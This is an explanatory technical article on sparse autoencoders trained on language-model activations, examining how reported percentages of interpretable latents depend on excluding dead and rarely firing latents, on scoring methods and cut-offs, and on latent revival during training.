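# Which features are counted when the interpretable fraction of a sparse autoencoder is reported

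## How a "percent interpretable" figure is built

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on the internal activations of another neural network, usually a language model. It rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for something a person can name, such as Arabic script or legal language, because the individual neurons of a language model often do not. Papers on SAEs often report what percentage of the features is interpretable in this sense. The denominator can be much smaller than the number of features in the SAE, because authors may leave out features that never fire, fire very rarely or fire on a large share of the text, and they usually rate only a small sample of the rest.

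### Latents and dictionaries

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work if only a few concepts are present at once. The study, from the AI company Anthropic, used SAEs to look for such combinations in a one-layer language model. The model has 512 neurons in its MLP layer, the block of neurons that follows the attention block.

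For every token (a word or piece of a word) the layer produces a vector x of 512 activations. The SAE approximates that vector as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_N(x)d_N

Here b is a constant offset, each dᵢ is a fixed direction of length one, and fᵢ(x) is the nonnegative strength of direction i on this token. A direction dᵢ and its activation fᵢ(x) make up a latent. The N latents form the dictionary, and N is its width. Many papers call latents features, but the word "latent" leaves open whether the unit corresponds to anything the model uses.

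The activations come from a single layer of weights:

f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

W and c are learned, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the average over tokens of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + … + f_N(x))

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The first term is the rebuilding error. The second is a penalty on activity, and it drives most activations to exactly zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drop the penalty and use a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets all the others to zero.

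The researcher chooses a dictionary's width, which is its number of latents, in advance. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons, and studied one run with 4,096 latents, named A/1, in most detail. One concept can take up more latents as the dictionary grows, so a percentage of latents is not a percentage of the model's concepts. For base64, a way of writing binary data as text, they found one latent in the dictionary of 512, three in A/1 and many more in a dictionary of 16,384. If all of these latents make sense to a reader, base64 adds one to the numerator in the smallest dictionary and three in A/1.

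### Firing frequency and L0

A latent fires on a token when its activation there is above zero. Its firing frequency, or density, is the share of tokens on which it fires:

rᵢ = (tokens on which latent i fires) / (all tokens)

One latent in A/1 fires on an abbreviation of the journal name PLOS ONE in citations. It fires on 0.02% of tokens, or one in 5,000, which is within this dictionary's typical range of one in a thousand to one in a million.

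L0 is the average number of latents that fire on a token. It equals the sum of all the firing frequencies:

L0 = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N

L0, the average number of latents that fire per token, equals the sum of the latents' firing frequencies, because both are the total number of firings divided by the number of tokens. With TopK, the researcher sets L0 directly, since exactly k latents fire on each token, except in the rare case where one of the k largest values is not positive.

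The average firing frequency is therefore L0/N. For a dictionary of 32,768 latents with an L0 of 128, both values that Gao and colleagues use in their comparisons, the average is 1/256, or about 0.4%. Individual latents can differ widely from this average, because a few that fire constantly can account for a large part of L0 while thousands of others hardly fire.

Latents that rarely fire are hard to judge. The judge needs examples of text on which the latent fires, and researchers collect these by running the whole dictionary on an evaluation corpus. A latent that fires on one token in a million will produce about 100 examples in a corpus of 100 million tokens, but only about one in a corpus of a million.

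### How a latent comes to count as interpretable

There is no agreed test of interpretability. Researchers give each latent a score and pick a cut-off, and a latent above the cut-off counts.

The score can come from a person. In the rubric that Bricken and colleagues wrote, the rater looks at text on which the latent fires, weakly as well as strongly, and at the tokens that the latent makes more likely to come next. From these the rater forms an interpretation, and then rates:

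- confidence in the interpretation, from 0 to 3
- how well the tokens that activate the latent fit the interpretation, from 0 to 5
- how well the promoted next tokens fit it, from 0 to 3
- whether the next tokens that do not fit have clearly weaker effects than those that do, 0 or 1
- how specific the interpretation is, from 0 to 3

The maximum score is 14, not 15, because a latent with full marks for its next tokens has no misfits for which it could earn the extra point. The authors found latents "quite interpretable" above a score of 8, which they describe as a very subjective impression. A cutoff of 6 or 10 could give a different percentage from the same ratings.

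Human rating is slow, so most large counts use automated interpretability, in which a language model explains each latent and tests the explanation. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces the approach to Bills and colleagues, who in 2023 had GPT-4 explain single neurons from text that activated them strongly. Bricken and colleagues adapted it to latents. They gave Claude 2, Anthropic's model, 49 text examples for a latent: some with strong activations, some with weaker ones, a few random texts, and some in which the tokens that activate it most appear in other contexts. The model wrote a short explanation. In a new conversation, it used that explanation to predict the latent's activation on every token of 60 further examples, each nine tokens long. The score is the rank correlation between these 540 predictions and the true activations. If the model predicted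 the same value for every token, the correlation is undefined, and the latent scored zero.

A simpler variant needs only a yes-or-no answer. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the model uses the explanation to decide whether the latent fires in a text, and the test includes texts in which the latent does not fire.

Scores of this kind can be high even when an explanation is too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fires at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covers every instance of "stop" still scores well under the method of Bills and colleagues, because that score depends mostly on recall, the share of the unit's actual firings that the explanation predicts. It depends much less on precision, the share of predicted firings that really occur. Gao and colleagues measured both, using explanations made of short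 token patterns, which take little compute. One of their examples has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. That latent would count as interpretable under a rule requiring a precision of at least 0.9, but not under one requiring a recall of at least 0.6.

The mix of test examples also affects the figure. Bricken and colleagues deliberately gave the model text on which the latent fires far more often than it does in ordinary text. When they reweighted the predictions to match ordinary text, many latents' scores fell very close to zero, although the explanations had not changed. If a latent fires on one token in 100,000, the tokens on which it doesn't fire carry nearly all the weight after the correction, so even a low rate of false alarms ruins the score. Under any fixed cut-off, reweighting like this would remove many latents from the numerator.

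Human and automated judges can disagree about which of two dictionaries is better. The same study trained an SAE on a copy of the language model with randomly shuffled weights. The human rating favoured A/1, but the automated activation score had a higher median for the shuffled model. The authors attribute this to the shuffled model yielding many latents that fire on a single token, which are trivial to describe and easy to predict. A percentage is hard to interpret unless the scoring method and cut-off are given with it.

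### From the dictionary to the percentage

Once the method and the cut-off are in place, six counts lead from the dictionary to the printed figure.

| Count | Latents it includes | What drops out at this step |
|---|---|---|
| N | every latent in the dictionary | nothing |
| N₁ | latents that fire at least once on the evaluation corpus | dead latents |
| N₂ | latents whose firing frequency lies within the chosen limits | rare latents, sometimes dense latents |
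| n | latents in the sample for rating | usually most of the remaining dictionary |
| m | latents with a valid score | for instance, latents with too few examples |
| s | latents above the cut-off | latents that the judge could not explain well enough |

The reported fraction is

p = s/m

The percentage reflects only the last two rows. If the sample is random, and latents without a valid score are no different from the others, p estimates the interpretable fraction of the N₂ latents within the frequency limits. These latents are the counted set, the ones to which the percentage applies. If a scoring procedure can only handle latents with, say, 20 or more examples, the counted set shrinks to the latents that meet that condition. The sample size, n, affects the precision of the estimate but not the counted set. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* scores 1,000 randomly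 drawn latents and reports 95% confidence intervals.

An interpretability figure can change a lot when only the set of counted latents changes. *Interpretable Company Similarity with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an interpretability of 62% for its average latent. For the top 1% of latents, ranked by the number of clusters in which they are important, it reports 80% under one clustering and 77% under another. The paper plots these values as interpretability scores, so they are probably average scores rather than shares of latents above a cut-off, but the choice of latents affects an average in the same way. The selection makes sense for the paper, where the latents that matter in many clusters are the most important ones to understand. But 80% would be a poor description of the whole dictionary, since the other 99% of latents must average about 61.8%.

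### Carrying the figure back to the whole dictionary

The whole-dictionary fraction is the number of interpretable latents divided by N, with nothing left out. To calculate it, split the dictionary into groups by firing frequency, so that every latent belongs to exactly one group. Let w be a group's share of the dictionary and p the fraction of the group that is interpretable. With four groups,

F = w_dead · p_dead + w_rare · p_rare + w_ordinary · p_ordinary + w_dense · p_dense

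and the four shares add up to one. This is plain bookkeeping and holds for any division into groups, as long as the same scoring method and cut-off apply throughout. In practice a paper rarely supplies all the terms. It may give the size of the groups it left out, but it has no rating for them.

Suppose the authors exclude a share e of the dictionary and find a fraction p of the rest interpretable. Write q for the unknown fraction of the excluded latents that is interpretable. Then

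F = (1 − e)p + eq

Since q cannot be lower than 0 or higher than 1, F must lie between

(1 − e)p and (1 − e)p + e

The distance between the bounds is e, whatever the value of p. An author who excludes 10% of the dictionary leaves a range ten percentage points wide, and a larger sample of counted latents will not narrow it. Only information about the excluded latents can do that. (The bounds also treat p as exact. Sampling error comes on top.)

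Subtracting F from p shows the direction of the error:

p − F = e(p − q)

The reported figure is too high for the whole dictionary if the excluded latents are less interpretable than the counted ones, and too low if they are more interpretable. Latents that rarely or never fire are usually expected to be less interpretable. The table gives the bounds for an illustrative reported fraction of 80%.

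| Share excluded (e) | Lowest possible F | Highest possible F |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76% | 81% |
| 11.2% | 71% | 82% |
| 25% | 60% | 85% |
| 50% | 40% | 90% |

Exclusions as large as the one in the last row could easily arise. In a replication summarized alongside the paper by Bricken and colleagues, the outside researcher Neel Nanda found more than half of his latents in a cluster that fires on fewer than one token in 10,000. If he had reported a percentage for only the other latents, readers would have learned very little from it about his dictionary as a whole.

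### Run A/1: what the study excluded

The 11.2% row describes A/1. Of its 4,096 latents, 168 were dead, which here means they fired on none of 100 million dataset examples (a different sample of text could give a different count). Another 292 were "ultralow density", meaning they fired on fewer than one example in a million and had other atypical properties. The authors say they excluded both groups from all further analyses.

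| Group in A/1 | Latents | Share of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | 168 | 4.1% |
| Ultralow density | 292 | 7.1% |
| Remaining | 3,636 | 88.8% |
| All | 4,096 | 100% |

With the same assumed p of 80%, which is not a finding of the study, the lower bound is 0.888 × 0.80, or about 71%. Adding the excluded 11.2% gives an upper bound of about 82%.

In this case the general bounds can be narrowed. A latent that never fired has left no examples from which to explain when it fires, so it is reasonable to treat the interpretable fraction of the dead group as zero. That lowers the upper bound to about 78%. The authors also say that almost none of the ultralow-density latents in their runs are interpretable. They call this observation anecdotal and give no count, but if it holds for A/1, the whole-dictionary fraction would be close to the lower bound of 71%.

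They add, again anecdotally, that almost all of the latents outside the ultralow-density cluster are interpretable. Rounding "almost all" up to 100% and "almost none" down to zero gives an interpretable fraction of 100% for the counted set and 88.8% for the whole dictionary, so even the most favourable reading of their impressions leaves an 11-point gap.

The exclusions are still defensible. Bricken and colleagues give the size of each excluded group and the rule that defined it, so a reader can do the calculation above. They also suspect that the ultralow-density cluster is an artifact of SAE training. If so, it has no bearing on whether the language model's own concepts are interpretable. But the cluster still makes up 7% of the dictionary, and anyone who uses the whole dictionary will encounter it.

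### Run A/1: what the human rating measured

The rating covered a small part of the 3,636 remaining latents. One author, Adam Jermyn, blindly scored 412 activation intervals across 162 latents and neurons, using the rubric with a maximum of 14. Even if all 162 had been latents, they would make up only 4.5% of the counted set.

The team divided the range between zero and the latent's highest activation into 11 equal activation intervals and sampled from them uniformly. The rater formed one interpretation of the latent from the whole range, then scored each sampled interval against it. The team chose this design to address a weakness they saw in their earlier work, which had looked mostly at the examples with the strongest activations. Many neurons with several meanings appear to have only one if the rater sees only those examples.

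How well the Arabic script latent in A/1 matches its label depends on how strongly it fires. Arabic text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires. That share rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% at activations above 5. The latent would therefore look like an almost perfect detector of Arabic script to a rater who saw only strong activations, but a rater who saw only the weakest would have reason to doubt the label.

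The median interval from a latent scored 12, and the median neuron scored 0, which means that the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. This large contrast supports the study's main claim that latents are much easier to interpret than neurons, but it does not give a percentage of interpretable latents. A median of 12 shows only that at least half of the rated intervals from latents scored 12 or more, and so were above the mark of 8. The true share above that mark could be 55% or 95%, for example.

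A share of intervals also does not translate directly into a share of latents. Suppose 100 latents have three rated intervals each, and 240 of the 300 intervals (80%) score above 8. If the 60 failures all belong to the same 20 latents, then 80 latents pass on every interval. If the failures fall on 60 different latents, only 40 pass on every interval, although all 100 pass on most of theirs. The same 80% of intervals can therefore give 40%, 80% or 100% of latents, depending on how the failures cluster and what a latent must do to count. The scattered pattern is plausible here because the study found that intervals with higher activations agreed with the interpretation better than intervals with lower ones, so a latent that passes at the top of its range may well fail at the bottom.

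This distinction is easily lost in secondhand accounts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular explanation of the study, describes the 412 as the number of neurons and latents the team graded. That makes the sample look about two and a half times its actual size and treats a score for part of a latent's range as a score for the whole latent.

Two other percentages in the study are easy to mistake for the fraction of latents that are interpretable. In a separate automated test, Claude used a latent's explanation to guess which tokens the latent makes more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time on average, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for random guessing. This figure measures the accuracy of the guesses, and a dictionary in which nearly every latent is moderately predictable could produce it. The second percentage, 79%, is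 the share of the MLP layer's contribution to the language model's predictions that remains when the SAE's output replaces the layer's real activations. An SAE can recover a large part of that contribution with latents that nobody understands.

*Decomposing language models into understandable components*, Anthropic's own summary of the work, also compares latents with neurons and gives no percentage of interpretable latents. It reports that latents score much higher than neurons, with both people and language models as judges. Some readers nonetheless formed a strong impression of what a good dictionary should look like. Angsten, who set out to replicate the study, began with high expectations and tended to blame latents that made no sense on poor training settings or a bug in the code.

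## Dead latents in the denominator

Dead latents made up only 4.1% of A/1, so excluding them could change its interpretable fraction by only a few percentage points. In some larger dictionaries most latents are dead, so a percentage calculated over live latents alone describes only a minority of the dictionary.

### Why latents die

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. When ReLU sets a latent's activation to zero, a tiny change in the latent's encoder weights leaves the activation at zero, so their gradient is zero too. A latent whose activation is zero on every token therefore gets no updates to these weights and tends to stay dead. With TopK, a latent can also die if its value is positive on many tokens but never among the k largest.

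Many latents are dead before training begins. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical settings on different models. They found almost no dead latents on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins. They trace the difference to the average of the activations. At the start of training the SAE's offsets are zero, and a latent with encoder weights w has this value before ReLU:

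w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation vector, and only the second term depends on the input. In the paper's example, one entry of x is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. If a latent's weight on the large entry is −0.01, that entry contributes −10 on every token. The other entries are too small to offset this, so the latent never fires, whereas with a weight of +0.01 it fires on every token.

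The authors measure the problem with the ratio γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, the size of the mean relative to the variation between tokens. They derive the share of latents that ReLU keeps silent on N tokens at the start of training:

P(dead) = Φ(−C/γ), with C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For 100,000 tokens, C is about 4.26, and the formula gives a dead share of 0.001% at γ = 1 and 39% at γ = 15, where γ = 15 is roughly the value for AlphaFold3. With ReLU, the share cannot pass 50%, because about half of all random directions point the same way as the mean. The limit is much higher with TopK. If the mean dominates completely, the same k latents rank highest on every token and all the others are dead. With k = 64 and 8,192 latents, 99.2% are dead. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ correlated strongly with the initial dead share, with rank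 correlations of 0.82 for the ReLU route and 0.89 for the TopK route.

Latents can also die later. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points to sparsity penalties that are too strong early in training, and to live latents that already cover the common patterns and leave little for the rest to improve. Overlap between feature directions can also kill latents. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) generated artificial activations from 1,024 known directions. Even TopK lost few latents when the directions were independent, but it lost over 95% of the dictionary when they overlapped heavily. With the same heavy overlap, the paper's own design, which combines two penalties, lost about 41%.

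### Dead after how many tokens?

The number of tokens N appears in the formula above because "dead" only ever means silent on the tokens checked. If a latent fires with frequency f, and its firings are independent of one another, the probability that it fires at least once in N tokens is

1 − (1 − f)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−fN)

A latent that fires on one token in 10 million should fire once, on average, in a check of 10 million tokens, but the chance that it never fires is e⁻¹, or 37%. Over 100 million tokens, that chance falls to e⁻¹⁰, about one in 22,000. So 37% of such latents would appear dead in the shorter check, but almost none would in the longer one.

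| Firing frequency | Looks dead after 1 million tokens | After 10 million | After 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 37% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 90% | 37% |

By the same formula, a latent with a frequency of 3/N has only a 5% chance of staying silent for N tokens. Silence over 10 million tokens is therefore good evidence that a latent's frequency is below about three in 10 million, but it doesn't distinguish a latent that fires once in 50 million tokens from one that never fires.

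Firings in real text are not independent. A latent for a person's name may fire ten times in an article about that person and then not again for a very long time. If a latent with a frequency of one in 10 million always fires in bursts of ten, a sample of 10 million consecutive tokens contains 0.1 bursts on average. The chance that the latent never fires in the sample is then about 90%, compared with 37% if its firings were independent. Taking a few tokens from each of many documents reduces this problem.

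A fixed number of tokens is also a harder test for a wide dictionary than for a narrow one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In all three, fewer than 300 latents fired on the average token. If 300 fired per token, the average latent would fire about 2,900 times in 10 million tokens in the narrowest dictionary but only about 90 times in the widest. Since many latents fire far less often than the average, more of them will fall below the cutoff in the wide dictionary even if nothing is wrong with them.

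Another of their results suggests that this may matter in practice. They looked at how often a concept must appear in the training text for a dictionary to be more likely than not to have a latent for it. In each dictionary, this frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The widest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was a little under one mention per 12 million tokens. A latent that fires once per mention of a concept this rare has a chance of at least e^(−10/12), or 43%, of staying silent for 10 million tokens. Some of the latents they counted as dead may therefore stand for real but rare concepts. The calculation does not show how many, and a latent that also fires on related text would be less likely to stay silent.

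Artificial data allow a cleaner check because the firing rate of every feature is known. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs on activations they generated from 16,384 known features. Some of their SAEs with low L0 had many latents that counted as dead over a million samples. These latents did fire occasionally, but far too rarely to be detected in a sample of that size. The rarest feature in the data fires about once in 2,000 samples, so a latent that tracked it would fire about 500 times in a million. The rarity of the features therefore cannot explain the dead latents, and they suspect that training settled into a poor solution. Real text has no known lower limit on how rare a concept can be, so a silent latent could be either a training failure or a detector for something unusual.

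Other definitions use a threshold above zero, which can remove many working latents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests a firing rate below 0.01% as an example and adds that the threshold should depend on the setting. That cutoff would remove much of the typical range in A/1. A latent at half the threshold still fires 500 times in 10 million tokens, plenty for a rater to look at. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives a threshold of 10⁻⁴ but does not make clear whether this is a firing frequency or a minimum activation strength.

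### Published dead shares

Gao and colleagues calculated their shares using the definition from Templeton and colleagues. The remedies in the table are an extra loss term and a particular way of setting the initial weights, both described below.

| Source | SAE | Dead means | Dead share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | 1,048,576 latents, Claude 3 Sonnet | no firing in 10 million tokens | about 2% |
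| Templeton and colleagues | 4,194,304 latents, Claude 3 Sonnet | same | about 35% |
| Templeton and colleagues | 33,554,432 latents, Claude 3 Sonnet | same | about 65% |
| Gao and colleagues | 2 million latents, GPT-2 small, no remedies | same | up to 90% |
| Gao and colleagues | 16 million latents, GPT-4, with remedies | same | 7% |
| Simon and colleagues | GPT-2 | no firing on any input | near zero |
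| Simon and colleagues | AlphaFold3 | same | 72% |
| Simon and colleagues | ESM3 (a protein model), different layers | same | 20% to 80% |

In Anthropic's three dictionaries, the dead share rises steeply with width. Going from 4 to 34 million latents added about 29 million latents but only about 9 million live ones. Width alone does not determine the dead share. The dictionary for GPT-4 is half as wide as the widest one for Claude 3 Sonnet and has about a ninth of its dead share. The language models and training recipes differ, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the remedies, but Gao and colleagues reported a dead share of 90% without them, so training choices can matter a great deal.

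The most recent of these studies suggests that the number of dead latents now depends heavily on the kind of model. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, but on many protein and vision models, even their best settings left most latents dead. A percentage that counts only live latents may therefore leave out little of the dictionary for a recent SAE on a language model, but could leave out most of it for one on a protein model.

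### What the dead share does to the percentage

Dead latents add nothing to the number of interpretable latents. If a is the share of live latents and p the interpretable fraction of these, the whole-dictionary fraction is

F = a · p

Suppose 35% of the latents in one dictionary are live, and 90% of those are interpretable. Then F, the interpretable fraction of all latents, is 31.5%. In a second dictionary, 98% of the latents are live and 75% of those are interpretable, so F is 73.5%. The first dictionary scores 15 percentage points higher if only live latents are counted, but 42 points lower if dead latents are counted too.

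The live shares in this example come from the widest and narrowest dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, but the interpretable fractions are assumptions. At these widths, the order reverses again for absolute counts, because the wide dictionary would contain about 10.6 million interpretable latents and the narrow one about 770,000.

Holding p constant shows the effect of the dead latents alone. The next table assumes that 80% of live latents are interpretable everywhere.

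| Dictionary | Live share | Whole-dictionary fraction | Interpretable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million, Claude 3 Sonnet | 98% | 78% | 0.8 million |
| 4 million, Claude 3 Sonnet | 65% | 52% | 2.2 million |
| 34 million, Claude 3 Sonnet | 35% | 28% | 9.4 million |
| 16 million, GPT-4 | 93% | 74% | about 12 million |

All four rows would appear in a paper as "80% interpretable". The absolute count of interpretable latents has the advantage of being the same whether or not an author includes dead latents. It also shows that the 34-million-latent dictionary has far more interpretable latents than the two smaller ones, despite its low whole-dictionary fraction.

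But part of the growth comes from dividing the same subject more finely, as with base64 in the dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also covered new subjects, with a group of latents about earthquakes that had no nearby counterpart in the smallest. Even the largest had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the language model could list them all, so millions of interpretable latents can still leave out much of what the model represents.

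### Whether dead latents belong in the count

The argument for leaving dead latents out is that they contribute nothing to the rebuilt vector on any token checked, so deleting them all would not change the SAE's output for that text. Dead latents are also easy to add, and doubling the dictionary's width with latents that cannot fire would cut F from 73.5% to about 37% without making any explanation worse. If the claim is that an SAE's active latents correspond to things people can name, p is the right figure and F is misleading.

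When Templeton and colleagues rescaled concept frequency by the number of live latents, the coverage curves of their three dictionaries nearly coincided. The number of live latents is therefore a better predictor of which concepts a dictionary contains than its nominal width.

Claims about width, training compute or capacity are different because they concern the whole dictionary, including its dead latents. Gao and colleagues write that dead latents make training "computationally wasteful" and substantially worsen the reconstruction error. For Templeton and colleagues, training compute grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so dead latents count in full. At 35% alive, each live latent takes about 2.8 times as much compute per training step as it does at 98%. Simon and colleagues write that a dictionary of 32,000 latents can represent at most 9,600 concepts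 if 70% of its latents are dead. They add that the surviving latents may have to combine several concepts. If so, dead latents also make the live ones less interpretable, and excluding dead latents from the denominator does not remove that effect.

Dead latents have probably distorted at least one published comparison that did not measure the percentage of interpretable latents. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a collection of tests for SAEs, measured feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one fires in its place. For instance, a latent for words that start with S may not fire on "short" because the latent for "short" already carries that information. The first results, from December 2024, showed less absorption in ReLU SAEs. After the authors switched to a newer training recipe for the ReLU SAEs, those SAEs showed the most absorption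 of all. In March 2025, the authors wrote that a high percentage of dead latents probably explained the earlier result.

They do not explain the mechanism, but their other findings suggest one. In the first round of tests, absorption generally got worse as dictionaries grew. An SAE with many dead latents works like a narrower SAE, so it would have looked better on this test than other designs of the same nominal width.

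### How revival changes the counted set

Researchers can also try to revive dead latents during training. The oldest method is resampling, which Bricken and colleagues used. It periodically gives dead latents new weights that point towards inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. Gao and colleagues resampled four times in their ReLU baselines, every 12,500 or 25,000 steps. Those baselines ended with few dead latents, about as many as their TopK models or fewer.

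For the TopK models they used an auxiliary loss called AuxK. It first computes the error that the live latents leave behind:

e = x − x̂

It then rebuilds this error from dead latents alone, using the ones with the highest values, typically 512. If ê is the result, the full loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

with α usually 1/32. The second term gives the dead latents a gradient, which pulls them towards whatever the live ones are missing. A latent qualifies as dead for this purpose after about 10 million tokens without firing, and the extra term adds about 10% to the computing cost. The other remedy is to start each latent's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder weights, so that the latent initially responds to the direction that it writes. In tests on GPT-2 small with 2 million latents, these two measures accounted for most of the reduction in dead latents.

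AuxK does not revive every dead latent. Simon and colleagues found that it helps latents that fail to rank among the k largest, but not those that a large mean in the data keeps below zero. These recover only as the SAE slowly learns to subtract the mean, and where the mean was very large, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps. Subtracting the mean from the data beforehand cut the initial share of dead latents from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), very sparse SAEs (those with a low k) took much longer to recover their dead latents, and some never reached 90% alive despite an auxiliary loss.

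Reviving dead latents adds them to the set that is counted, so the reported percentage can fall even though the dictionary has improved. Suppose that 30% of a dictionary's latents would stay alive without revival, and that 85% of these are interpretable. Revival then brings another 60% of the dictionary to life, half of it interpretable, and leaves the original survivors unchanged. The interpretable share of live latents falls from 85% to about 62%, while the interpretable share of the whole dictionary rises from 25.5% to 55.5%.

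| | Live share | Interpretable fraction of live latents (p) | Whole-dictionary fraction (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without revival | 30% | 85% | 25.5% |
| With revival | 90% | 62% | 55.5% |

F more than doubles, while p drops by 23 points. In this example, p falls whenever the revived latents are less interpretable than those that had stayed alive, and F rises if any of the revived latents are interpretable. Comparing two training methods by p alone may therefore favour the one that leaves more latents dead.

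In a TopK SAE, reviving dead latents also makes the average live latent fire less often, because the number of firings per token is fixed. With k = 32 and 2 million latents, of which 10% are alive, the average live latent fires on one token in 6,250. If all of them are alive, it fires on one in 62,500. A revived latent may therefore no longer count as dead but still fire too rarely to be scored reliably.

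We don't yet know whether revived latents are as interpretable as the others, and the available evidence is indirect. Gao and colleagues thought that most latents in their GPT-2 small dictionaries seemed interpretable, even on random examples of text that activated them. AuxK had removed almost all dead latents from these dictionaries, so this impression should cover revived latents too, but they gave no count. They were less positive about GPT-4, where a large fraction of the random activations did not yet fit a single meaning. In that dictionary, 93% of latents were alive, so a low share of dead latents does not guarantee that the live ones are interpretable.

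Chanin and Garriga-Alonso provide evidence from artificial data, where they can compare latents with the true features. They worked with Matryoshka SAEs, in which the first 128 latents must reconstruct the input on their own, then the first 512, and so on up to the full 4,096. The usual auxiliary loss trains every dead latent on the error of the full dictionary. They instead trained each dead latent on its own group's error, which is much larger for the early groups. This left fewer dead latents and improved quality scores, especially at low L0. The improvement is partly automatic, because a dead latent never detects its matching feature and so lowers the average score.

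Simon and colleagues also report better latents after subtracting the mean. On ESM3, an SAE trained this way recovered more biological concepts than an ordinary one with four times as many latents. But this method prevents most latents from dying, so the result is little evidence about latents that die and are revived. A direct test would be to record which latents resampling or AuxK revived, draw random samples of equal size from these and from the latents that never died, and score both in the same way.

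## Latents that fire very rarely

A latent that fires on one token in a million isn't dead, but a rater has few examples to judge it by. Authors often exclude latents that fire below a minimum frequency. In A/1 this removed 292 latents, more than the 168 that were dead. The effect on the reported fraction depends on what the excluded latents are. They could be failed units of the SAE or detectors for rare concepts.

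### Two humps in the frequency histogram

Firing frequencies span several orders of magnitude, so researchers plot them on a logarithmic scale. Bricken and colleagues often found two humps in the histogram, which suggests that the rare latents are a separate group rather than the tail of a single distribution. They called the left hump the ultralow density cluster. In their run A/16, it lies around 10⁻⁷, or one token in 10 million, and the right hump lies around 10⁻⁵. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, reports that the cluster contained most of the latents in very wide SAEs.

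A frequency floor could be set in the gap between the humps, but in wide dictionaries with a strong sparsity penalty the humps often overlap, and frequency alone no longer separates the two groups. Bricken and colleagues could still tell them apart using two more measurements, the latent's offset and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors. The dot product measures how closely the direction a latent writes matches the direction it detects. It is close to 1 for ordinary latents but spreads widely around zero in the ultralow group.

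### Nanda's replication

Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) is the most detailed early study of such a group. Nanda trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on the 2,048 MLP neurons of an open-source one-layer language model, using 2 billion tokens. He called a latent "ultra-low frequency" if it fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. About 60% of the latents, some 9,800, met this definition, and the histogram of firing frequencies had two clear peaks. In A/1, only 11% of latents were dead or ultralow. Nanda thought the difference might be due to his simpler resampling method, which just gave latents new random weights.

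Removing the rarely firing latents reduced the share of the MLP layer's contribution that the SAE recovered only from 92% to 91%. These latents seemed uninterpretable to Nanda.

He then compared their encoder vectors, which determine what a latent responds to. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In this group, 97.5% of the encoder vectors had a similarity above 0.95 with the group's average, so thousands of latents responded to nearly the same thing. The latents' decoder vectors pointed in many different directions. On one input, about 95% of the group fired at once, which would be virtually impossible if more than 9,000 such rare latents fired independently.

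A second SAE, trained from a different random seed, produced almost the same shared direction, with a similarity of 0.96 between the two averages. Nanda took this as a sign that the direction reflects something true about the language model, but he could not find out what. The texts that activated it most strongly showed little pattern, and its activation dropped after edits that did not seem to change the meaning. The direction was not concentrated on a few neurons, and it did not match the layer's average activation. He also trained an SAE whose weights had to stay at right angles to the direction, and it formed its own group of rarely firing latents with a new shared direction.

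In the comments, he guessed that the group was an artifact of SAE training that had picked up on some odd property of language models. He called the recurrence across seeds "by far the weirdest result".

The encoder vectors are so similar that a rater cannot treat these latents as 9,800 separate cases. If someone found a clear meaning for the shared direction and counted every latent in the group as interpretable, that one finding would raise the whole-dictionary fraction by 60 percentage points.

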